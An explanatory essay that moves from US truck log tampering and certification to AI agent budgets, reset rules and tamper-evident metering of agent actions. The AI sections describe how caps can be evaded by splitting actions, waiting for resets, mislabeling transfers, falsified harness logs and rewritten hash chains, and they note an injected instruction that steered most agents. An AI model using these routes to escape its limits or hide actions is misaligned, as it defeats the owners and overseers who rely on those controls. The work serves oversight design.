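Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have been able to order a driver off the road for 10 hours specifically for tampering with an electronic log. CVSA then made tampering a focus of its annual inspection campaign, International Roadcheck, on 12 to 14 May. Inspectors issued 146 out-of-service orders for tampering, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026). They made 53,271 driver inspections, so about 1 in 365 led to such an order. They issued another 266 orders for other kinds of false logs.

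The true rate is almost certainly higher. A well-made forgery looks like a legal log, and an inspector usually needs a receipt or another outside document to expose it. CVSA also announces the dates and focus of Roadcheck months in advance, so a carrier that falsifies logs can park its trucks for the three days it runs.

### The claim of a 56 percent higher crash rate

CVSA also combined the US results of the Roadcheck inspections with two years of crash and inspection records to compare carriers' safety. It estimated that carriers cited for tampering had a rate of reportable crashes 55.7 percent higher than that of other carriers, according to *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026). The ATA's report on log fraud repeats the figure, rounded to 56 percent.

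CVSA warns that the study found only an association. Another of the study's results supports this warning. Carriers cited for tampering also had significantly more trucks that inspectors ordered off the road for defects, and false logs do not cause defects such as worn brakes. A carrier that cheats on hours probably also saves money on maintenance and may hire less experienced drivers, so it could have more crashes even if its logs were accurate.

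The crashes come from a two-year history and the citations from three days in May 2026, so a carrier may have started tampering only after some of its crashes. Inspectors may also examine a truck's logs more closely if its carrier has a bad record, which would make past crashes increase the chance of a citation.

Distance could also explain some of the gap. A truck driven 90 hours a week covers more miles than one that stops at 60, and would have more crashes in a year even if every mile were equally safe. Undetected tampering would make the figure too low, because the comparison group must include carriers that tampered without getting caught.

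Long hours make drivers tired, and in the Williamsburg crash investigators traced the whole sequence from tampering to fatigue to the crash. Tampering therefore plausibly causes some of the extra crashes, but how many can't be determined from the 56 percent figure. Better evidence might come from comparing carriers' crashes before and after they lose a rigged device, provided they don't buy another one.

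### Revocations since 2025

FMCSA has responded mainly by removing devices from its public list, and the pace has risen sharply.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2025 | FMCSA revoked 38 devices, over 80 percent more than in 2024 |
| December 2025 | FMCSA announced a new vetting process |
| January to early November 2026 | FMCSA revoked 60 more devices |
| 12 November 2026 | FMCSA revoked 121 devices, and providers withdrew another 12 |
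| 18 November 2026 | FMCSA reinstated one of the 121 |

In May 2026 the list had more than 960 approved devices and about 360 revoked ones. The 133 devices removed in November equal about one-seventh of the number approved in May.

Revocation does not prove fraud, and a carrier reading the list of revoked devices can't tell a rigged device from one with a technical fault. In its routine notices, such as those of 30 December (FMCSA, 2025) and 12 February (FMCSA, 2026), FMCSA says only that the devices failed to meet the minimum requirements. It described the November removals as an attack on fraud but gave no reasons for individual devices. It reinstated Forza ELD less than a week after revoking it, without explaining what had been wrong or how the maker had fixed it.

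Carriers have until 12 January 2027 to replace the other 120 devices, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). After that, inspectors will treat drivers still using them as having no log and order those drivers off the road. According to Garner-Bunch's *Cracking down on fraud*, the original announcement gave carriers up to 60 days but also told inspectors to cite drivers from 24 November, without explaining how both could apply.

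In the meantime, these drivers must use paper logs or logging software, so the immediate remedy for electronic fraud is often a return to the paper logs that electronic ones replaced. This still makes sense when a device is rigged, because its log looks more trustworthy than a paper log but is no more reliable.

### Why revoked devices return under new names

FMCSA says self-certification has made it easy for companies to register noncompliant devices or re-register revoked ones. Since no outside laboratory examines the software, a provider can register the same code under a new company and product name and declare it compliant. Meiborg told Patton that providers do this within a week of a revocation.

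The agency works much more slowly. Its 2015 procedure could leave a faulty device on the list for about three months, and carriers then get up to 60 days to replace it. That gives customers of a rigged product time to switch to its successor without a gap in service.

The 12 devices that FMCSA revoked on 20 May 2026 included Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which CCJ found had shared an address and ownership with Phoenix ELD. A basic check of addresses and owners would have shown that the three were connected, though the connection does not prove that they used the same software.

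Checking owners would not be enough, because separate companies often sell the same product. Researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, an industry group that studies truck cybersecurity, say that dozens of listed devices may run on shared software platforms. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) argues that devices with the same fault can therefore stay on the list after FMCSA removes one brand. *White-labeled and vulnerable* (Ohr) adds that relying on makers to certify such products leaves them open to manipulation. But if FMCSA could identify the platform behind each device, it could investigate every product that uses that platform after finding a problem in one.

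So-called chameleon carriers use the same tactic, closing after they collect violations and reopening with a new name and federal number. A former Super Ego driver told CBS he was instructed to print the new details and duct-tape them to the truck. Derek Barrs, the head of FMCSA, called this a "front door problem", meaning the agency has to stop such companies before they register.

The vetting process of December 2025 was an attempt to do this for logging devices. FMCSA called it a "complete overhaul" but has not explained in detail how it works, and it did not introduce independent testing. Barrs has since criticised self-certification himself, comparing it in Land Line's *FMCSA, don’t go down the self-certification road again* to leaving a shop unattended.

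FMCSA may still replace self-certification by changing the regulations. In 2022 it asked for comments on certification, revocation and other parts of the device rules, and received more than a thousand. The government's 2026 agenda scheduled a formal proposal for November, but FMCSA had not published it when it reinstated Forza on the 18th. The change will not end the exemption for engines from before 2000, which the Department of Transportation promised in June to keep.

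### The remedies on offer

The ATA published six recommendations in November 2026, which FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* lists.

| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Automated checks | Software flags impossible distances, out-of-sequence files and altered driver details for people to review |
| A US presence | Providers must have a verified base in the country, so that authorities can hold them to account |
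| Better investigations | FMCSA sets up formal procedures for fraud reports and gets more staff and money |
| Independent certification | Qualified outside bodies test devices, while FMCSA keeps control of the standards and enforcement |
| Continuing reviews | Devices, certifiers and registrations all face regular checks |
| Updated standards | FMCSA revises the technical rules as new kinds of fraud appear |

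Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, reports that the ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of these fairly quickly without new regulations. Automated checks would be a sensible start, because they would catch logs that show trucks travelling at 130 miles an hour, at little cost. But a careful forger would soon learn to produce plausible speeds, and the checks might have missed the log that somebody shifted by three days. An inspector found that flaw only by comparing the log with a fuel receipt.

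Independent certification has wide support. Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* reports that CVSA wants it too. Certification would make re-registration harder, since a laboratory could recognise code it had already rejected. But a laboratory tests a device as the maker submits it. A provider could pass with software that keeps accurate logs, then change the software in the next update or let support staff alter logs on its servers. The recommended continuing reviews are therefore at least as important as the first test, and they would need to cover who can alter stored records.

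OOIDA opposed the mandate in any form and blames self-certification for many of the problems that followed. In March 2026 it warned Congress against a similar approach for driverless trucks, objecting that a bill did not require the federal government to verify companies' safety claims. The same argument would favour having FMCSA certify logging devices itself. FMCSA would not depend on fees from the makers it tests, as a private laboratory might. But it has about 350 investigators for some 700,000 trucking companies, so it would need many more technical staff.

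OOIDA and the ATA both support the GHOSTRUCK Act, which Representatives Greg Steube and Dave Taylor introduced in late June 2026. It would allow only drivers, dispatchers and carriers physically in North America to edit logs. Its sponsors argue that current law does not clearly prohibit edits from abroad, and that US authorities cannot reach the people who make them.

The bill could make prosecutions simpler, but it addresses the editor's location rather than what the software allows. Erasing recorded driving time is already illegal from any location, and a dishonest provider could hire editors in the United States. OOIDA also welcomes a guarantee that drivers have the final say over carriers' edits. Drivers already have to approve suggested edits, but this rule has not protected drivers whose carriers pressure them or whose provider ignores it.

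### Canada's independent tests

In Canada, an accredited outside body must test and certify a device before carriers may use it. Some suppliers objected to the delay and expense. FreightWaves quotes Mullen, a former head of FMCSA, explaining why the United States had not done the same: "money and resources were a problem."

Canada has approved far fewer devices than the United States and has since removed far fewer. The low number of removals is encouraging, but it also depends on how many devices are listed and how hard the regulator looks for faults. It is still unclear whether certification has reduced cheating.

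The Ontario case also shows that certification can't prevent someone from inventing a co-driver or deliberately cutting a device's power. Both methods would work even on a device its maker hadn't rigged. Independent tests mainly address fraud by the maker, so carriers and police must check who is driving and why a device keeps failing.

### Europe's sealed recorders

European trucks use a tachograph, a recorder whose design must pass independent security tests before it goes on sale. Under Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, only approved fitters and workshops may install or repair one. They seal its connections, and a workshop must inspect it at least every two years. A sensor, usually on the gearbox, detects the truck's movement and sends protected signals to the recorder.

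National authorities issue each driver a personal smart card, and a driver may hold only one. The recorder stores the driver's activity on the card and in its own memory, and signs the data with a cryptographic key when someone downloads them. If a carrier altered its downloaded copy, the signature would no longer match. In the American system, the provider holds the signing key.

These safeguards have not ended fraud. Drivers have borrowed colleagues' cards, which works much like inventing a co-driver. A strong magnet beside the sensor can stop it from detecting movement, so the recorder shows the truck as parked and the driver as resting while the truck is on the motorway. People have also hidden electronic devices in trucks to interfere with the sensor's signal.

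The EU responded by requiring new recorders from October 2012 to compare the sensor's data with a second source of motion data. Newer models also record satellite positions. Neither measure stops drivers from recording work away from the wheel as rest, because European drivers also select "rest" or "other work" by hand.

Still, most of these methods require tampering with each truck separately, and an officer may find the magnet or the wrong card. An American provider can alter all its customers' logs from an office, leaving nothing in the truck for an officer to find.

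## When a budget on an AI agent should refill

Rest makes a driver fit to drive again, but pausing or restarting an AI agent does not undo what it has already done. Most caps on agents today refill on a timer or with each new session. That works for controlling cost, which is the purpose of most of these caps, but it would not work for a budget meant to limit harm.

### The caps agents run under now

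Developers can cap an agent's steps, running time, spending or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Model providers also limit how much each customer can use over a few hours or a week. The table covers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex; and Docker, which supplies software for running agents.

| Cap | What it counts | What refills it | Main purpose |
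|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's turn limit | Rounds of tool use in one run | A new run | Stopping endless loops |
| Anthropic's task budget | Tokens in one task | A new task | Cost, speed and a tidy finish |
| Anthropic's session budget | Cost of the model's work | Someone raises or removes the cap | Cost |
| Docker's budget | Dollars, tokens or working time | A new session or a server restart | Cost |
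| Anthropic's usage limits | A customer's total use | Five hours from the first message; a fixed time each week | Capacity and fair access |
| OpenAI's Codex limits | A customer's total use | A five-hour or weekly schedule, or a free or purchased reset | Probably capacity and cost |

These caps differ in how firmly they bind. The budget in Anthropic's *Task budgets* is advisory. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens, which helps it prioritize its work and finish in an orderly way. The turn limit, however, ends the run. Anthropic notes that without any limit, the agent continues until the model decides it has finished.

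The session budget pauses the agent. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this with an agent researching a market report under a cap of 10 cents. The agent stopped at 12 cents, because the platform checks the total only between requests to the model. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed its work and finished at $1.83. Waiting would not have refilled this budget. But whoever raises the cap only has to enter a larger number and can do so without reviewing what the agent has done, and Avilla suggests that a supervising program could make the decision.

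Docker's time budget counts only the time an agent spends working. Docker's *Budget* explains that a budget based on clock time could run out during a coffee break. A truck driver's 11-hour limit likewise counts only driving time, while the 14-hour window runs on clock time. An agent and any helpers it creates, called sub-agents, share one budget, since ten helpers with $5 each could otherwise spend $50. A user who starts ten sessions can still spend $50, because each new session has its own budget. Restarting the server also resets the count to zero, even if the agent then resumes an old conversation.

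Anthropic's usage limits let customers bunch their use. The company says the five-hour period starts with a customer's first message, and the whole allowance comes back when it ends. Someone who sends one short message at 9 a.m. and starts serious work at 1:30 p.m. could use up the allowance by 2 p.m. and a second one by 2:30. Airline pilots could do much the same at the end of a calendar month under the older rules. Anthropic's weekly limit keeps customers from doing this all week, and the bunching may not strain its computers much because customers' five-hour periods start at different times.

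OpenAI also lets some subscribers pay to restore their five-hour and weekly allowances at once (OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*). Others receive free resets to save for later, and a setting lets the assistant itself use one when 10 percent or less of an allowance remains (OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*). OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for several weeks in the summer of 2026, then restored it for one group of subscribers in August (9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*). These practices are reasonable for a limit that shares out computing capacity, but they would make no sense for a safety limit, just as it would make no sense for FMCSA to sell a tired driver another 11 hours of driving.

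A cost cap gives some protection, because an agent that has gone wrong eventually runs out of money. But cost is a poor guide to harm. Avilla's agent spent $1.83 reading web pages, while an agent could delete a company's database with a single command that costs a fraction of a cent.

Some researchers do treat budgets as a safety measure. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They propose that each increase in an agent's freedom to act should come with a budget, independent checks and a requirement that changes can be reversed. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change anything.

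### What a fresh session restores

A model works from its context, the text of the current session. When a session nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software condenses the earlier part (compaction). This can lose details, so an agent's work may get worse as a session goes on.

OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* advises users whose agent keeps compacting without making progress to start a new chat with a short summary of the goal and the work so far. A new session may therefore restore an agent somewhat as sleep restores a driver. But this is troubleshooting advice for one fault, and it does not establish how soon an agent's work declines or how much of the decline a new session reverses. Sleep laboratories tried to answer those questions for drivers.

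OpenAI adds that starting a new chat does not reset the user's usage limits. Docker also keeps counting usage after a compaction, and it counts the compaction itself toward the budget. Both companies track the amount an agent has used separately from the agent's condition, as the rules for airline pilots do.

Neither company's budget counts the lasting effects of an agent's actions, which a reset doesn't undo. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied conflicting information. Even the leading models failed more than 58 percent of the closing steps, often because they forgot to release a lock on a shared resource or to hand over the work. Starting a new session clears such an agent's context but doesn't release the lock. Someone can release it later, but nobody can take back a customer list that the agent has emailed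 to a stranger.

### A thousand small risks

Resets also don't reduce the risk that builds up over many actions. Suppose a reviewer approves each action separately, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. The chance that 1,000 actions cause no harm is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63 percent.

Splitting the work into ten sessions of 100 actions does not reduce the overall risk of harm. Each session has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one harm, but the chance across all ten is still 63 percent. A cap of 100 actions per session would therefore provide no protection if the agent could start another session as soon as one ended.

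Fresh sessions would help if the agent got worse as it went on. If the chance of harm per action doubled to 0.2 percent after the first 100 actions of a session, one session of 1,000 actions would have an 85 percent chance of causing harm at least once, compared with 63 percent for ten sessions of 100. So it can be worth resetting the agent's context, but each action still carries some risk.

The right budget also depends on whether the harms are independent. If all 1,000 actions relied on one shared detail, such as an account number that could be wrong, there might be a 0.1 percent chance that all of them caused harm and a 99.9 percent chance that none did. The expected number of harms would still be one, but the owner would face a small chance of a disaster instead of a large chance of a minor loss, and might need a very different budget.

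### The irreversibility budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a way to count lasting losses directly. An earlier framework for military AI agents used the same name for a simpler cap that a human had to renew.

Before an agent acts, the software that runs it charges the agent's budget for the loss likely to remain after any refund, repair or cancellation. It uses a pessimistic estimate, the 95th percentile, which the actual loss should exceed only one time in twenty. The estimate comes from a description of the tool and a separate pricing service, never from the agent.

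The software then adds the charge to three running totals, for the agent, its project and the customer who owns both. If any total would exceed its budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority to approve it. It reserves the charge before the action and returns it if the action is cancelled or reversed. Each budget covers a window of time, and whoever sets it decides when it refills, using short windows to limit sudden bursts of activity and longer ones to limit slow campaigns.

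Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, subject to a rate limit, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 a day. It could recover 75 percent of an order's value on average, so the expected loss on a typical $15,000 order was $3,750. The pessimistic charge for that order was 52 percent of its value, or $7,800.

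For most of the simulated day the agents rarely bought anything. Then a price alert made each of them 100 times more likely to buy for 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps. On average, the agents propose about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

| Control | Number of agents | Average loss as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caps on each agent | 50 | 2.4 |
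| Separate caps on each agent | 200 | 9.7 |
| Separate caps on each agent | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.48 |
| Emergency stop once losses reach the limit | 50 | 1.03 |
| The same stop, reacting 50 time steps late | 50 | 2.2 |

The 50 agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs when they had separate caps, even though every order was within the rules, but never when they shared a budget. The emergency stop worked less well than the shared budget because it reacted to losses that had already happened.

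The figure of 48 is less surprising than it looks, because Mohammadi kept the company's limit at $250,000 while increasing the number of agents from 50 to 1,000, and the overshoot rose in proportion. The useful finding is that capping each agent does not cap the company's total, however carefully someone sets the caps.

The shared budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, all of which got past the separate caps. It let through $459,000, however small the orders were, because it counted their value, not their number. At 52 percent of value, $459,000 uses up about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget. Limiting each agent to 5 percent of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

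An attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. When the paper's simulation ran for three windows and the budget reset after each, 72 percent of a paced campaign got through. Adding a single longer-term cap, set at 1.5 times the limit, either shut down ordinary work or had no effect. These results suggest that a safety budget with a regular reset mainly slows an attacker down.

A budget that doesn't refill also has a drawback. After the price alert used up the day's allowance, ordinary orders had to wait. Letting someone approve up to 50 extra actions per window restored 93 percent of that later work and added $75,000 of risk. These approvals were counted in a separate account, so the extra risk was visible and did not enlarge the ordinary budget.

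### When the price of an action is wrong

The budget limits the total of the charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are about right. When Mohammadi halved the charges, the company's real losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs, and the account didn't show it. Charging four times too much was safer, but the agents could then carry out only 5 percent of the purchases they proposed. If someone has to guess the charges, it is better to guess high, because people notice when work stops.

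Labels can also be wrong. When a group of agents falsely labeled final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge, they moved $1 million and broke the limit in 77 percent of runs.

Events that affect every order at once are the hardest problem. In another test, the price alert also cut the share the company could recover from 75 percent to 25 percent, as might happen if every supplier refused refunds during a shortage. If 52 percent of each order is charged to the budget, a budget of $250,000 allows about $481,000 of orders. Losing three-quarters of that would cost the company about $361,000, while the account would still show it within its limit. Real losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the system detected the alert almost immediately. A delay of five time steps still left 39 percent of runs over the limit, and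 a delay of ten was no better than not detecting it at all.

Shared causes of this kind seem realistic. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one test, a malicious instruction planted where many agents would read it led an average of 84 percent of those agents to take the same outside action.

Everything else in the paper comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose both the losses and how much of the budget each action uses. They acknowledge that this makes the budget look safer than it may be, and that leaving out refunds makes it look more restrictive. The simulation is good evidence that separate caps can fail together, because that follows from simple addition, but it doesn't show that anyone can set the amount for a deletion or a leak accurately enough for the shared budget to work.

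### Insurance prices and agents' own estimates

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) also charges for each action before it happens, but compares the action with a safer alternative. If an agent wants to delete a table from a database, for example, the safe alternative is to log the request. The charge reflects the extra risk of deleting the table, and comes out of a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts. When the reserve can't cover an action, the agent has to take the safe alternative or ask a human.

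Chen sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. The boundary between small and large payments stays fixed regardless of the remaining reserve, so a large budget doesn't let an agent treat large refunds as small ones. Commitments to outsiders go to a human by default, because Chen considers it impossible to put a price on reversing an obligation to someone the system doesn't control. This default is sensible, because some actions should need approval even when plenty of budget is left.

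Small payments carry no charge in this scheme because the contract approves them in advance. That rule alone would give an agent a reason to split a large refund into many small ones. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting gains nothing within a single contract boundary, but the proof doesn't cover splitting across boundaries, each of which has its own reserve. Mohammadi's shared total is better suited to an owner who runs many agents at once.

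Chen also measured how much reserve was needed in each of four settings before the system released half of the agents' authority to act. The amount ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22. A budget that is generous for one kind of work may therefore be far too small for another, and a single figure for all work, like the truck driver's 70 hours, is unlikely to be feasible.

An easier way to set a budget would be to ask the agent how much it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on puzzles, web research, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They recorded each agent doing a task without a limit. Then they replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to declare the task impossible.

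In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. On tasks they eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget, and typically predicted failure only in the last 20 percent. Training improved one small model, but its ranges still contained the true figure at most 47 percent of the time.

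These were estimates of tokens, money, time and storage space, not of danger, and newer models may do better. Still, an agent that regularly expects to finish soon should not be able to refill its own budget on that basis. Night workers in the restart experiments similarly misjudged their own recovery.

An agent's prediction that it will fail is more useful. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So it seems reasonable to let an agent's judgement end a run early but not extend one.

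### Candidate rules for refilling

The rules in this part are inferences from the transport record and the research above, not tested practice.

The hours rules use one clock for recovery and exposure because a driver's fatigue and crash risk both depend on time at work. An agent's recovery and exposure do not both depend on time at work, so its owner should keep separate budgets for things that recover in different ways.

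| What the account tracks | Example | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's condition | A long session that the software has condensed several times | A fresh session, if tests show that it helps |
| Resources used | Tokens and computing time | A new allowance, on any convenient schedule |
| Losses that someone may still reverse | An order the supplier will still cancel; a deleted file with a backup | Proof of the cancellation or the restored file |
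| Permanent losses | A payment to a fraudster; a leaked customer list | Nothing, though the owner may approve a new budget |

When a budget refills with time, a rolling window is better than a fixed reset. If an agent may spend $10,000 a day and the count returns to zero at midnight, it can spend $20,000 in the few minutes around midnight. With a rolling 24-hour window, it can't spend the second $10,000 until 24 hours after it spent the first.

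But a budget should refill over time only if the owner can replace what was lost. A company that can afford to lose $10,000 this week can probably afford it again next week, out of new income. Customers whose medical records leaked in January are still exposed in February, so a leak should not drop out of the count after 28 days. For harms like that, a lifetime limit makes more sense than a rolling one, and for the worst of them the limit should be zero without human approval.

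Caps over several periods, like those for pilots, would limit both bursts and slow campaigns. An agent might have limits of $10,000 in any 24 hours, $30,000 in any 7 days and $60,000 in any 28. It could then spend $10,000 a day for three days, but would have to average no more than $15,000 a week over the four weeks. The figures need care, as Mohammadi's failed longer-term cap shows, because a long cap can be so tight that the agent stops halfway through the month or so loose that it never applies.

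The most important change would be to make a reset depend on a check as well as elapsed time. Inspectors can't check whether a driver has slept, but the state of an agent's work is often easier to verify. A supplier can confirm a cancellation, a bank can confirm a refund, and a test can show that a restored file matches the backup.

Suppose an agent places an $8,000 order, and 52 percent of that, or $4,160, is charged to its budget. If the supplier confirms that it has cancelled the order and refunded it in full, the whole $4,160 goes back into the budget. If the supplier refunds only $6,000, the company has lost $2,000, so $2,000 stays charged and the other $2,160 goes back. If no confirmation arrives, nothing goes back, however many days pass.

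Under this rule alone, small losses that nobody can reverse would slowly use up the budget, and the owner would eventually have to grant a new one. The owner should first review what the agent did with the last budget, which a program that raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it would not do. The record should keep the totals for both budgets, so that a series of renewals does not look like a single modest limit.

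There should also be a way to finish safely, as there is for a flight already in the air. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. Before the agent starts, the software could set aside enough budget to complete or undo the whole change. Because agents tend to underestimate what they need, the software should base that amount on records of similar jobs.

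### Objections

Agents don't tire, which is a good argument against giving them rest periods. Ten idle hours restore nothing, and an agent that has worked all night in short sessions may be as reliable as one that has just started. The case for limiting exposure doesn't depend on fatigue, because the 63 percent in the earlier calculation assumes that the agent performs exactly as well on its last action as on its first. An idle period is useful only if someone uses it to review what the agent has done.

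Copying is a more serious problem. The hours rules can limit each driver because nobody can drive two trucks at once, and carriers had to make up co-drivers to evade the limit. An agent's owner can run a thousand copies openly and cheaply, so the budget has to belong to the owner and be shared by every copy. Docker's sub-agents share a budget this way within a session, and Mohammadi's purchasing agents share one across a company.

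One faulty agent can use up a shared budget and stop the rest. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue project cut the work another project could complete to 48 percent, and limiting each project to 60 percent of the shared budget raised that to 89 percent. Owners may also get around a limit by having accounts with several suppliers. A truck driver's weekly total counts hours worked for every carrier, but Anthropic's usage limit covers only Anthropic's products, so someone who reaches it can carry on with OpenAI's.

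The hardest objection to answer is that risk has no agreed unit. Hours are a poor measure of fatigue, but everyone knows what an hour is. Counting an agent's steps would be just as simple but much less informative, because one step might read a file and another might run a script that deletes 10,000 files. A cap on steps could also encourage agents to do more in each step, much as accurate logs seem to have encouraged some truckers to drive faster. Money works well as a unit for purchases, but Mohammadi concedes that leaks, outages and reputational damage may not convert into dollars, and suggests a separate budget for each kind of harm.

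An owner could set separate caps on things that software can count, such as dollars paid, records deleted and messages sent to outsiders. The owner then wouldn't have to decide how many deleted records are equivalent to a $1,000 payment. But the cap on messages would still count them all alike, although one that contains a password could do more damage than a thousand routine replies.

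## Who measures what an AI agent has used

A budget restrains an AI agent only if the meter that counts use against the cap is accurate. Electronic truck logs failed mostly where someone who gained from extra hours could alter the count or choose what went into it. An agent's meter could fail in the same way, and how easily depends largely on where it runs.

### Five places for a meter

The operator is the person or company that runs the agent. The harness is the software that sends the agent's requests to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The table's last two columns are partly inferred from who controls each part and who pays whom.

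| Where the meter sits | What it can count | Who could alter the count | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent reports | The agent, or anyone who can influence its instructions | The operator, from a low count |
| The harness | Model requests and actions | The operator and the harness's developer | The operator, from a low count |
| The operator's other systems | Emails delivered, money paid, files deleted | The operator's administrators | The operator, from a low count |
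| The model provider | Tokens and requests for each account | The provider | The provider, from a high count, if it charges by the token |
| Hardware | Computing work, and which software ran | The chip's maker, or someone who defeats its protection | Whoever owns or rents the machine |

Asking the agent is the least reliable method. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had leading models predict how many tokens they would need to fix software faults. Every model underestimated its use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A report after the work might be more accurate than these forecasts, but the harness already handles every request and can count them without asking the agent.

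Usually nobody checks the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log that the same software wrote.

Such records can be wrong even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single action, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked actions that the model had requested. A token count based on those records would be too low.

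The operator's other systems offer a partial check. A company's mail gateway, for example, counts outgoing emails independently of the harness. If a separate team runs the gateway, the people who want the agent to keep working can't easily change the gateway's log. But both teams work for the same company, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that controls its own log.

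Some customers of the companies that make truck logs wanted low counts of hours, whereas a model provider that charges by the token gains from a high count of tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, explain that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider could therefore bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model had produced it as one.

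They also built a test for this, in which an outside auditor sends prompts to the provider and compares the reported token counts with the number the model would normally use for the same text. On models from three families, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest one. However, the auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which the provider of a closed model would have to share. Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer never sees the text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could overstate its length or pad it with filler.

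For a safety budget, overcounting is the less dangerous error, because it stops the agent early. The more serious limitation is that the provider can't see what the agent does with the model's answers, such as sending emails or making payments. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the provider, which sees the requests and the account behind them, and the people an agent harms, who see only its actions.

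Some chips can attest to their software by signing a statement of what is running, which could show which program did the counting. But *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' work, cites trusted hardware only for tracing how developers built a model, not for recording what an agent does. Even if a chip attested to the meter, that would not show that every action passed through the meter.

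### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash chain is the usual protection against later changes to a log. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. With a good method, changing the data changes the code, and nobody can in practice find other data that gives the same code. The check values in truck logs are much weaker.

Suppose an agent makes three payments from a $20,000 budget. The log calculates a hash for each entry from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

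| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid $4,000 | 000 | 7a1 |
| 2 | Paid $9,000 | 7a1 | c4e |
| 3 | Paid $2,000 | c4e | 5d9 |

The agent has spent $15,000 and has $5,000 left. If someone later changes the second payment to $900, the log shows $13,100 left. But entry 2 now has a different hash, say 08b, while entry 3 still contains the old one, c4e. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

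A more careful forger would also recalculate entry 3, so that it contains 08b and ends in a new hash, b72. The log would then be consistent, and nothing in it would reveal the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite.

An outside party therefore needs to hold a checkpoint. After entry 3, the operator signs a statement that the log has three entries and ends in 5d9, and sends it to an auditor or a timestamping service. The forged log ends in b72, so it doesn't match the checkpoint. The operator can't claim that the auditor invented the checkpoint, because the operator signed it.

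*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a design in which each checkpoint covers the latest hash, the length of the log and the counters that enforce the agent's limits. If someone drops the last entry or lowers a counter, the check fails. Rolling the log back to an earlier state doesn't reset the counters, so the agent doesn't regain its budget. Checkpoints don't protect entries made after the latest one, so an operator who sends checkpoints weekly has up to a week to rewrite new entries.

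Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built and tested a system of this kind in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). It combines entries into batches and publishes one 32-byte code per batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. On artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. Publishing the codes for 100,000 actions, in batches of 100, cost $2.30.

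### Actions missing from the log

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the record after the harness wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder isn't guaranteed to receive every action.

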